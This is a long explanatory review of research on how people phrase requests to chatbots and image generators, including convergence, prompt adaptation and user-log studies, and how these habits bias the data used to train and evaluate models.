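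P(click) = P(person looks at that position) × P(person clicks, having looked)

Suppose 1,000 people search for "paris hotels". Page A, in first place, gets 200 clicks, and page B, in third place, gets 120, so A looks better by click count. To measure how much position matters, the search engine shuffles results at random for a small share of searches. The same page gets 30 clicks per hundred searches in first place but only 10 in third, so people look at third place a third as often. Dividing B's 120 clicks by one third gives 360, the expected number if B were in first place. A was already in first place, so its count stays at 200, and the comparison now shows that people prefer B when they see it.

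The correction assumes that position only affects whether people look at a result. If people also click the top result because they trust the engine, as they did in the experiment by Joachims and colleagues, A's clicks still make it look better than it is. The correction also makes chance matter more, because each click on B now counts three times. It can't help a page the engine never showed, since that page has no clicks to reweight.

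Bias is harder to correct for a developer who trains a chatbot on people's requests. A search engine's operator has a record of where each result appeared and can shuffle the order to measure how position affects clicks. A chatbot's log doesn't contain what a traveller would have asked a travel agent, and shuffling the log can't recover it. If travellers never mention a frail parent because they expect a machine to ignore that detail, the developer can't tell from their requests that it matters to them, just as a search operator can't tell from clicks whether a page nobody saw was useful.

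## Do people write differently to chatbots than to other people?

Because a chatbot writes back, people can pick up its style as well as bring their own habits to it. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that customers write more bluntly to chatbots than to human staff. Blevins found that people accommodate to ChatGPT about as much as they do to each other. Both findings can be right, because Zhang and Yu measured the overall style of people's messages, while Blevins measured how closely each message follows the one before it.

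### Blunter, but no less informative

Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

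The customers seem to have changed their wording but not their requests. But someone with a customer service problem has to give much the same facts to anyone who might solve it. A person planning a holiday can leave more out, so the result may not apply to short requests like "paris hotels".

The politeness gap is also smaller than it sounds. Zhang and Yu published only percentage differences, but another part of their study shows how high the raw scores could have been. When they had Claude rewrite messages to human agents in a more formal style, the average politeness score rose by 67.5%. The maximum score is 5, so the original messages averaged at most 5 / 1.675, or about 3, which isn't especially polite. If the messages in the main comparison were similar, those to chatbots averaged at most 3 / 1.145, or about 2.6, and the gap was no more than 0.4 of a point.

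Zhang and Yu could not release the private messages and report no comparison with human ratings, so outsiders can't check the scores. They also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter but give no figures for length. A more serious problem is that nobody assigned customers to a human or a chatbot at random. People with quick, simple questions may have ended up with the chatbot more often, and they might have been just as curt with a person.

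Experiments that change only what people believe about their partner avoid this problem. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had people type to a program that gave scripted replies, telling some participants that it was a program and others that it was a person in the next room. Those who thought they were talking to a person did far more to establish a relationship.

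*More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) studied customer service in which human employees work behind a chatbot. According to Zhang and Yu's summary, customers who knew about the employees wrote longer messages, with more complex sentences and a higher share of function words. They did so mainly to make a good impression. These studies make it more likely that the conversation partner caused the difference Zhang and Yu found, but they don't confirm its size.

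### Does the blunter style confuse a model?

Companies often train customer service models on old conversations between customers and human agents. Zhang and Yu tested whether this causes problems when customers write to a chatbot instead. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to read a customer's first message and pick its purpose from a fixed list. They used about 13,000 messages to human agents for training and 1,357 messages to chatbots for testing.

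They then had Claude rewrite the training messages in two styles, terse and formal. For example, a polite request for help with flights and hotels for a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse style, while the formal version opened with "Good afternoon!" and ended with thanks. The table shows how each change affected accuracy, relative to the model trained on the original messages.

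| Training messages | Test messages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Terse rewrites only | As customers wrote them | −2.6% |
| Formal rewrites only | As customers wrote them | −1.8% |
| Originals and both kinds of rewrite | As customers wrote them | +2.9% |
| Originals only | Blunt messages rewritten to resemble messages to humans | −1.9% |

Zhang and Yu conclude that a model performs best when trained on a wide range of styles. But the mixed-style training set was three times as large as the others, so the extra examples may have helped regardless of their style. The gain was also modest, since an improvement of 2.9% on 1,357 test messages means at most about 39 more correct answers.

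Surprisingly, training on terse messages made the model worse at understanding terse customers. Zhang and Yu attribute this to the narrow range of styles. Claude's blunt messages may also differ from what customers type. Rewriting the customers' own messages probably failed for a related reason, since rewording can remove small cues to what the person wanted.

Zhang and Yu did not report how accurate the model was on new messages to human agents, so the test doesn't show how much the blunter style lowered accuracy. But none of the style changes moved accuracy by more than 3%, which suggests that wording alone is a fairly small problem for this task.

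### Following the partner's lead

Blevins studied what happens within a conversation. The data were up to 5,000 WildChat conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Blevins checked each message for nine classes of function words, such as articles and pronouns, and for common nouns, and then calculated a convergence score for each feature:

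Convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the partner's message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose a user sends a chatbot 100 replies, and 40 of them contain a negation such as "not". Fifty of the replies come straight after a chatbot message with a negation, and 24 of those also contain one. The user's rate is 48% after a negation and 40% overall, so the score is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. A score of 0 would mean the chatbot's use of negation made no difference, and a negative score would mean divergence.

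To see what is normal between people, Blevins calculated the same scores for two collections of English conversations. One contains everyday dialogues, and the other contains online chats in which people asked for help with Ubuntu, a computer operating system.

| Whose replies | Function words, average | Common nouns, average | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People writing to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
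| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 | −0.005 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| ChatGPT writing to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 | 0.213 |

The technical chats are the better comparison because people bring similar questions to ChatGPT. Users converged slightly more with ChatGPT than people in those chats did with a human helper. Negation stands out because people barely converged on it with each other. Blevins suggests that users may be responding to ChatGPT's strong tendency to copy their negations.

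The scores reflect topic and message length as well as copying. Two people discussing a file will both use the word "file", and a long message is more likely than a short one to contain almost any feature. Long chatbot answers can also hide convergence. If nearly every answer contains an article, nearly all of the user's messages follow an answer with an article, which pushes the score towards zero. The match between ChatGPT users and people talking to each other is therefore approximate. Blevins also had human conversations for comparison only in English.

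ChatGPT converged much more than its users did. Its average score for function words was roughly two to three times theirs in every language. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, found a similar tendency in other models. They had sixteen models take over one side of existing dialogues, then compared each reply with the human's original. In 79% of the combinations of model and dialogue collection, the model reused significantly more words from the previous message than the human did. Models trained to follow instructions generally converged less than versions without that training, so the tendency probably doesn't come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

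### A blunt style can still shift

Blevins's convergence score subtracts how often a person uses a feature anyway, so it doesn't capture differences in register. For example, 80% of a traveller's messages to a human travel agent might contain an article such as "the", rising to 83% just after the agent uses one. With a chatbot, the figures might be 50% and 53%. The score is 0.03 in both cases, even though the traveller writes in a much more clipped style to the chatbot.

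An older experiment found both patterns in the same people. In *Conversation with and through computers* (1991), the psychologist Susan Brennan had people type requests for information to a partner. The partner was always a human following a script, but some participants thought it was a computer. According to a later review, *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010), this group used fewer personal pronouns and acknowledgements, and at first wrote shorter messages. But both groups wrote more when the partner gave long answers and less when the answers were short. By the second half of the conversation, message length no longer depended on whether people thought the partner was human.

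So people can use a separate register for machines and still converge with them at the same rate as with other people. Convergence can also gradually remove part of that register, as it did with message length in Brennan's experiment. Zoltan-Ford (1991) found that people copied the length of a program's output and adopted a terse style more easily than a conversational one.

Users of modern chatbots don't seem to copy length as readily. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people wrote messages of similar length to a friendly chatbot and a direct one, though the chatbots' replies may have differed more in tone than in length. In one sample of WildChat conversations with GPT-4o, the median user message was 18 tokens (words or parts of words) and the median answer was 271. Few people would always answer a friend's long letters with one line, but chatbot users have little reason to write more once their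 request is clear.

### Do users become more like the chatbot as they talk?

*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) studied 1,319 English conversations of at least five exchanges. It compared the function words in each user message with those in the chatbot message just before it, and with those in a random chatbot message from another conversation. If the user's function words are closer to those in the preceding message than to those in the random one, at least one of the two has adapted to the other.

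To find out who was adapting to whom, Chen and colleagues ran the comparison in both directions. The extra similarity was 0.068 for the chatbot's messages, about 1.8 times the 0.037 for the users'. The chatbot adapted most in its first answer and then held steady. Users started lower, and their extra similarity grew by about 0.004 with each turn.

Blevins measured how strongly people respond to each message and found no consistent change over a conversation. This is compatible with the two writers becoming more alike, because small adjustments can add up even if the strength of the response stays constant.

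The growth that Chen and colleagues found was also limited to "I", "you" and their related forms, and did not appear in articles, prepositions or conjunctions. It was absent from conversations about coding and strongest in a mixed group that included translation, brainstorming, role play and casual chat. The user's messages became more similar to the chatbot's over time in only about half of the conversations.

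Some of this may not be accommodation. In the recordings of telephone conversations between strangers that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, people also said "I" less as the conversation went on. If users do the same with a chatbot that rarely says "I", their style will become more like the chatbot's even if they aren't responding to it. The strangers on the telephone became slightly less alike overall, perhaps because one told stories while the other listened. Chen and colleagues warn against attributing the difference between the two sets of conversations to the chatbot, since one set was spoken and the other typed.

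*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a study of 148,484 conversations with AI in mainland China and Hong Kong, reports that users and the AI converged in meaning about 77% of the time but diverged in language about 57% of the time, with the AI doing most of the accommodating. Divergence isn't necessarily a reaction to machines, as the telephone conversations show, but the finding is a reason not to assume that everyone who chats with an AI starts to write like one.

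### Borrowed words and beliefs about ability

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists found that people readily adopt a computer's vocabulary. In *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996), students queried a small database through what they thought was a computer. If a student asked which college someone attended, the system might use the word "school" in its answer. The answer showed that the system had understood "college", but the next time students referred to the same thing, they switched to the system's word 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. When the system first asked whether by "college" they meant "school", they switched 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking.

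In Brennan's experiments with pairs of people, speakers kept using the terms they had settled on with a partner 46% to 52% of the time, even when a simpler word would have done. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but people seemed at least as willing to adopt a computer's words as a person's. They used the computer's words more often immediately than after a delay, which fits automatic alignment. Many still used them after talking about several other things, so they may also have been choosing words they expected the system to accept.

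Holly Branigan and colleagues tested more directly whether believing a partner is a computer affects people's choice of words. Participants took turns naming pictures with an unseen partner, which was always the same kind of scripted program. In one experiment described in the 2010 review, participants twice used the usual name for an object, such as "bench", and the partner appeared to understand. The partner then called it a "seat". Participants who believed they were playing with a computer switched to the unusual name 67% of the time, compared with 15% for those who thought the partner was human.

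In another experiment, everyone knew that their partner was a computer, but some saw a start-up screen for a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date, and others saw one for an "Advanced version" with a current date and a review praising its sophisticated technology. The program behaved identically in both cases and made no errors, yet people copied more words from the supposedly basic one. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reported, across five experiments that included both typing and speech, that people aligned more with a "computer" than with a "human", and more with a less capable computer than with a more capable one.

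Beliefs about the partner mattered less for sentence structure. After reading "the chef handing the swimmer the jug", people tended to describe the next picture in the same form, rather than the form of "the chef handing the jug to the swimmer". They copied a supposed computer more than a supposed human only when the new picture needed the same verb, and copied both equally when it needed a different one. Branigan and colleagues suggest that people automatically copy any partner to some extent, and copy more when they notice that it could make them easier to understand.

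For a developer, a borrowed word is a minor distortion because the user is still asking for the same object. A log from the picture game would contain "seat" far more often than people would normally say it, and training on that log might teach a model its own vocabulary as if it were the user's.

These experiments also help explain why ChatGPT users converge at a normal rate. If they thought of it as a limited machine, they should copy its words more than they would a person's. Blevins also suggests that people accommodate to a system as they would to a person once it writes coherently enough. An earlier study found that people accommodated differently to bots, but those bots often gave incoherent replies.

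People may be blunt with chatbots because they see no need to impress them, rather than because they doubt that chatbots can understand words like "please". This would fit the customers who wrote more fully once they knew that humans were involved. If so, better understanding alone would not make people more polite to chatbots, although it could make them less inclined to simplify their words.

People may be slow to change how they write to computers. In an experiment that Branigan and colleagues describe, people copied more words from a supposed non-native speaker of English than from a native one, but the difference disappeared when they could see that their partner understood them. When the partner was supposedly a computer, people kept copying heavily despite the same evidence of being understood.

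## Do people keep adapting as they gain experience and models improve?

Developers train new models partly on prompts that people wrote for old ones, so it matters for preference learning how quickly people drop old habits, such as typing keywords like "paris hotels" into a modern chatbot.

### What new prompts add to a new model

The strongest causal evidence comes from image generation. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment from December 2023 in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Participants saw the target picture next to their own earlier prompts and images, and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image put them in the top fifth. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three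 systems without saying which: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 silently rewriting each prompt first.

The researchers then generated ten images from every prompt and had a program score how similar each one was to the target, with 1 as a perfect match. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2, a small gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and the gap widened as they made more attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about half of the words for both models, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

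Some of the gain came from the better model and some from the different prompts. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts people had written for each model on both models.

| Prompts written for | Images made by | Similarity, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | – |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 higher |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 higher |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | No reliable difference |

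Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the total gain. The other 49% came from replacing them with the more detailed prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3. On DALL-E 2, the new prompts did no better than the old ones, apparently because the older model couldn't use the extra detail.

The even split is uncertain. Calculated from the published p-value of 0.024, the 95% range for the contribution of the new prompts is about 0.001 to 0.015, so they could account for very little of the gain or most of it. Each person also used only one model, so the experiment shows that people end up writing differently for different models, but not how easily someone used to DALL-E 2 would adapt their prompts after an upgrade.

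When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. OpenAI had added the rewriting step to improve images in general, and GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning. Someone who wants an attractive picture may welcome those changes, but these participants were trying to copy a particular picture that GPT-4 couldn't see. The rewriting may also have made it harder for them to learn from their attempts, because they didn't know their prompts were being changed.

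Prompts for text models may carry over better. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic changes to the old prompt produced a clearly better one. But developers had already tuned that prompt carefully, which few people do for everyday questions.

### Phrasing settles within a few conversations

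In everyday use, people seem to experiment much less. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users over about 140,000 conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. In the first message of each conversation, they separated the task from the wording around it, such as the "please" in "please write a Python program". One user began with "please" and "i need", and within seven conversations was typing only the task.

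The 2,032 most persistent users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, roughly two every three conversations. Their wording settled after about five conversations. By then, the average user had two to four ways of phrasing a request and rarely added another. Users settled on different phrasings, so there is no sign that they were all discovering one best way to address a chatbot.

People tended to keep using the words they used early on. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues argue that the early conversations themselves shape later habits, but someone who says "please" to everybody would produce the same pattern. The study's statistical model allows for each person's general tendency to use a word, but each user has only one set of first conversations, so the model can't cleanly separate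 the effect of those conversations from habits the user already had. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the logs can't establish cause.

People may loosen these habits when they switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues identified 246 GPT-3.5 users who tried GPT-4 when WildChat began to offer it. Their last few conversations with GPT-3.5 were worded much alike, but their first few with GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a beginner's conversations differ from one another. This fits the idea that people experiment again when they know the model has changed. However, these users chose to switch, and they may have used GPT-4 for different tasks. Wording varies with the task, most of all when people want emotional support. The comparison also covers at most five conversations before the switch and five after, so it doesn't show whether the new phrasings lasted.

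### New users change the average

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Bing Copilot, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last quarter.

Individuals changed little. Their sentences became 6% to 10% longer, and the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by 2% at most. The number of different purposes and topics in their conversations fell by 10% to 30%. These are averages, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

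Over the same six months, Copilot's users as a whole changed about three times as much. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced these trends mainly to newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users as soon as they joined. A company that looked only at overall traffic might conclude that people were learning to use the chatbot in new ways, when most were using it as they had before.

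The differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. From their first conversations, frequent users wrote longer sentences and brought more complex, work-related tasks. We therefore can't learn much about how practice changes a person by comparing beginners with heavy users.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026), from the company that makes the Claude models, gives more support to the idea that people learn. In February 2026, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was still about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have learned to get more out of Claude, but notes that early adopters may differ from later users, and that people who got poor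 results may have left.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same people over time, which avoids the first problem, and found smaller gains. Neither measure of success is very reliable, though. Anthropic used Claude's assessment of each conversation, and Hicke and Tomlinson used another language model's. When Hicke and Tomlinson labelled a sample of conversations by hand, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time.

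### Who is in WildChat?

Much of what researchers know about real conversations with chatbots comes from WildChat, including Blevins's convergence scores and the habits that Zhu and colleagues describe. But WildChat's users aren't typical, because they got free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M, a later version of the collection, with the Copilot logs. WildChat's mix of tasks was closer to that of Copilot's heaviest users than its occasional ones. The table shows the share of conversations on three topics among the least active users in each dataset (those who appeared on ten days or fewer).

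| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

People planning a trip to Paris are therefore scarce in WildChat. Some entries aren't ordinary conversations. In the full collection, 39% of entries begin with a long block of text that at least a hundred entries share, often because someone was giving a model thousands of similar tasks. Most of the most common templates appeared after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out the later data. The collection that Zhu and colleagues used ended in May 2024, before most of these templates appeared.

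WildChat also has no user accounts. Researchers identify people by scrambled internet addresses, so one person with two devices may count as two people, and several people sharing a connection may count as one. These errors could hide real changes in a person's behaviour or create false ones. The Copilot data track users by account and browser, so they have less of this problem. They also show people changing little, so the stable habits in WildChat probably don't come only from its unusual users.

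### Are requests becoming less explicit?

Over a longer period, prompts to ChatGPT seem to have become sparser. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that people had chosen to share publicly. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The first two rows of the table cover only requests to carry out a task, while the others also include questions asking for information.

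| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task requests that name the action | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| The same, opening messages only | 67.6% | 55.4% |
| Prompts with a politeness marker | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Incomplete sentences | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Pasted material with no instruction | 3.9% | 7.6% |

A request names the action if it contains a verb such as "translate" or "summarise". Someone who once wrote "translate this to English" might now write only "to English", or paste in an essay without saying that it needs editing. Longer conversations explain only part of the decline in requests that name the action. Later messages can leave more unsaid, and the 2025 sample contained more of them, but the share of requests that named the action also fell by 12 percentage points among opening messages.

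Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people have come to trust ChatGPT to infer what they mean. The drop in politeness may partly be the shortening of requests counted a second time, because their list of politeness markers includes phrases such as "could you". Someone who shortens "could you translate this?" to "to English" drops a politeness marker along with the verb.

The comparison can't show that anyone changed their habits, because the researchers did not follow the same people from year to year and ChatGPT gained many users in between. Suppose that people who used it in 2023 still named the action in 63% of their requests in 2025, while newcomers did so in 33%. If each group wrote half of the 2025 requests, the average would be (63 + 33) / 2 = 48%, the figure Šekrst and Karlić found, without anyone having changed their habits. The Copilot logs show that newcomers can shift an average in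 this way. People's reasons for sharing conversations may also have changed.

Technical users may be moving in the opposite direction. Šekrst and Karlić found the reverse of these trends in a preliminary sample from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and prompt writing, though they give no figures. People often post prompts on these forums for others to use, so they may write more tersely in prompts they don't share.

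Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, read 30 pairs of earlier and later WildChat prompts and also found that the later ones tended to be longer, with more rules about format. But one of their examples closely matches a template for writing image descriptions that Hicke and Tomlinson counted more than 145,000 times in the larger collection. A few people or programs reusing such templates could make the average prompt look more sophisticated without many users learning anything.

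Whatever the reason, changes in prompts can affect a model trained on them. Seegmiller and Preum trained small language models on WildChat prompts up to a certain date and tested them on prompts from later months. These models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% against models trained on data up to the month of the test. Another language model judged the answers. The difference could come from new topics as much as from new ways of asking.

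### Why the experiment and the logs differ

Jahani and colleagues gave people unusually good conditions for learning. Participants made at least ten attempts at the same picture, saw each result beside the target, and could triple their pay by doing well. The traveller, however, has no ideal answer to compare with the list of ten hotels. Zhu and colleagues point out that chatbots give a passable answer to almost anything, so people have little reason to wonder whether different wording would have produced a better one.

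The studies also measured different things. Jahani and colleagues looked at successive attempts at one task, while Zhu and colleagues looked only at the first message of each conversation. Someone who spends ten messages improving a request and then starts the next conversation in the usual way would show adaptation in the first study and a fixed habit in the second. Zhu and colleagues also set aside the content of each request before measuring its wording, so a user who adds three sentences describing a picture may show no change.

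So people can readily add detail when they see that it helps, yet they keep a few stock ways of starting a conversation. The added detail matters more for preference learning, but the logs are weakest here, because neither the way someone opens a message nor the length of their sentences shows how much of their situation they leave out.

### When a better model needs fewer words

People wrote more for the better image generator but seem to have spelled out less for ChatGPT as it improved. A simple model that Jahani and colleagues use to describe prompt writing can account for both. Write θ for how capable the system is, s for the user's skill, x for the effort that goes into a prompt and k for the cost of each unit of effort. Then:

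Quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Net benefit = quality − kx

In Jahani and colleagues' formula, the net benefit is greatest when the level of effort is x = ln(θs/k) / (θs). This best level rises until θs is about 2.7 times k and then falls, although they write that it rises as the system becomes more capable. The table shows three cases with s = 1 and k = 0.1.

| Capability (θ) | Best effort (x) | Resulting quality |
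|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 2.6 | 88% |

Putting effort into adapting to a system helps most when the system is moderately good. With a poor system the effort makes little difference, and a very good one gives good results without it. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured where real systems fall on this curve.

The formula also ignores that a model can replace some kinds of effort but not others. If someone pastes in a letter in French and adds "to English", a capable model can infer the missing verb. No model can work out the details of a target picture from a few words, so participants in the experiment had good reason to keep describing it. Similarly, even a very good model can't know about the tired parent unless the traveller mentions them, now or in an earlier conversation. People who get used to leaving out what a model can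 infer may also leave out details that only they can provide.

People can therefore adapt to a capable machine without writing precise commands. Šekrst and Karlić note that it is normal for people to hint at a request and let the listener work it out. The 2025 prompts are more like human conversation in this respect, though their lack of courtesy makes them less like it.

### Testing new models on old prompts

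Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor by running both on prompts from past users. In the image experiment, this would have shown only about half of DALL-E 3's advantage, because the old prompts lacked detail the new model could use.

In a theoretical paper, *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) points out that if users have learned to avoid tasks the old model did badly, its logs will contain few examples of them. A new model that is much better at those tasks will then look hardly any better overall when tested on those logs. Even a trial with real users may miss the improvement if they stick to their old requests, and judging by the Copilot and WildChat logs, many probably would.

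If users do notice, the comparison can go wrong in the other direction. Li gives an invented example in which an old and a new model both succeed at 90% of routine writing tasks, but the old one succeeds at 30% of difficult tasks and the new one at 70%. The new model's first answers are so good that most of its users follow up with something difficult, while most users of the old model ask for something routine again. On this second request, the new model succeeds 72% of the time and the old one 83%, so a developer who compared only those two figures would keep the worse model.

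## Do people change what they ask for as well as how they ask?

Leaving the tired parent out of a request for Paris hotels can be sensible, because describing the parent takes time and the chatbot's usual answer may be good enough. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) modelled this trade-off formally in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. Jahani and colleagues' formula related effort to the system's capability and the user's skill, but the important factors in this model are how unusual a person's want is and how hard it is to explain.

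### When is it worth saying more?

In the model, each person's preference is a single number, such as how many hours of sightseeing they want in a day. The AI has the correct distribution of preferences across the population, but no information about the individual. If the person says nothing, the AI gives the default output, which is the population average. The more precisely they describe what they want, the further the output moves from the default towards their preference.

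People choose how much to say by minimising:

Loss = fidelity error + λ × information shared

The fidelity error is the squared distance between the output and what the person wanted, and λ is the cost of communicating. People can also do the task themselves at a fixed cost and get exactly what they want.

Write d for the distance between a person's preference and the average, in standard deviations, and w for the share of the AI's uncertainty that remains after they have described what they want. If they say nothing, w is 1. The expected loss is then:

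Loss = w²d² + w(1 − w) − (λ/2) ln w

The first term is the pull of the default, since the answer is on average w parts default and 1 − w parts preference. The second is the error from describing the preference imprecisely, and the third is the effort. With λ at 1, each halving of the uncertainty adds about 0.35 to the effort, so removing all of it would take infinite effort.

Suppose travellers want six hours of sightseeing a day on average, with a standard deviation of two hours. The traveller with the tired parent wants only two hours, which is two standard deviations below the average, so d is 2. If the traveller says nothing, the plan will have six hours a day and the loss will be 2² = 4. The traveller does best by lowering w to about 0.22, which gives a loss of 0.19 + 0.17 + 0.76 = 1.12. The plan then averages 2.9 hours a day, still almost an hour too long. The table compares this traveller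 with others.

| Sightseeing wanted | Average plan received | Fidelity error | Effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 4 hours | 5 hours | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 hours | 2.9 hours | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |

People with unusual preferences lose most overall, because the default is little use to them and getting something better takes effort. But people who want about 4.3 hours get the worst-matched answers, because they are just close enough to the average that saying what they want isn't worth the effort.

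The model also shows why outputs become more alike. Anyone who wants between about 4.3 and 7.7 hours keeps the default, so 61% of travellers get the same six-hour plan. Everyone else gets a plan closer to six hours than they want. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than preferences do, and vary even less as communication gets harder.

Making communication easier helps, for instance by letting people save facts about themselves in a chatbot. If λ fell to a quarter of its value, the traveller's plan would average 2.3 hours and the loss would drop to 0.41. Even then, 46% of travellers would keep the default.

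The traveller with the parent will stop using the chatbot to plan the trip if planning it by hand costs less than 1.12. In the basic model, where this cost is the same for everyone, the people with the most unusual preferences leave first, and the chatbot's logs then contain nothing about what they wanted.

The default may also be skewed. If developers train the AI on data with too few unusual preferences, it gives less weight to what people with those preferences tell it, so they have to explain more or accept a worse answer. People near the average gain almost nothing from this, since most of them keep the default anyway.

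Castro and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not observe any users. They assume that people know what the default will be and how much a better description would improve on it, but real travellers often have to guess.

### What people think a chatbot can do

Easier communication won't help a traveller who believes that a chatbot would ignore the parent anyway.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form such beliefs. They showed online participants a test question and asked how likely a language model was to get it right. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

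For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to find pairs that would change people's minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colour would do little to change people's expectations in chemistry, but that a wrong answer was more likely to change them. Similarly, a traveller who sees a chatbot get a museum's opening hours wrong might decide that it can't plan a gentle day either.

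People can also expect too much of a model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Someone who sees its successes may trust it with all mathematics, and get more wrong answers than if they had used a weaker model only for arithmetic. The researchers also compared people's predicted expectations with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 matched the expectations best when missed opportunities and mistakes counted equally, but worst when mistakes counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model. However, scores in the latter test ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old.

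Developers can at least see the effects of overconfidence, because the failed requests appear in the log, unlike the ones people never make.

Vafa and colleagues asked people for estimates rather than having them choose tasks for a model. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand decisions to an AI, and the strongest predictor of whether they did was how accurate they believed it to be. The link was strongest for grammar, weaker for travel and weakest for questions about images, which people mostly handed over anyway. If beliefs matter this much, a few early failures could put people off tasks the model does well, much as some of the diary keepers stopped asking Siri to set timers. But an experiment like this includes only tasks the researchers thought of, so it can't show which requests people never think to make.

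### Standards that shift with the answers

People who say exactly what they want may still change their minds when they see an answer. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, saw this happen while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. Nine professionals with experience of building on language models used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Eight of the nine checked how well GPT-3.5 had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Participants marked answers as good or bad and set standards for a good answer, and EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

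At least five of the nine participants changed their standards as they went along, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some changes added a standard after a participant came across a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted an existing standard to fit what the model produced. Two participants at first required every item in an answer to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require this of only most items. Another, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink a rule about hashtags after noticing that the model sometimes kept "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike".

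The hashtag case looks like ordinary learning, since the participant had found a gap in their rule. The proper-noun case is harder to judge, because the two participants may have realised that "every" was too strict, or they may have given up on a standard that the model kept missing. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work, so criteria drift can happen without a machine. Their study had no human-written answers for comparison, so it can't show whether people lower their standards more for a model than for a person.

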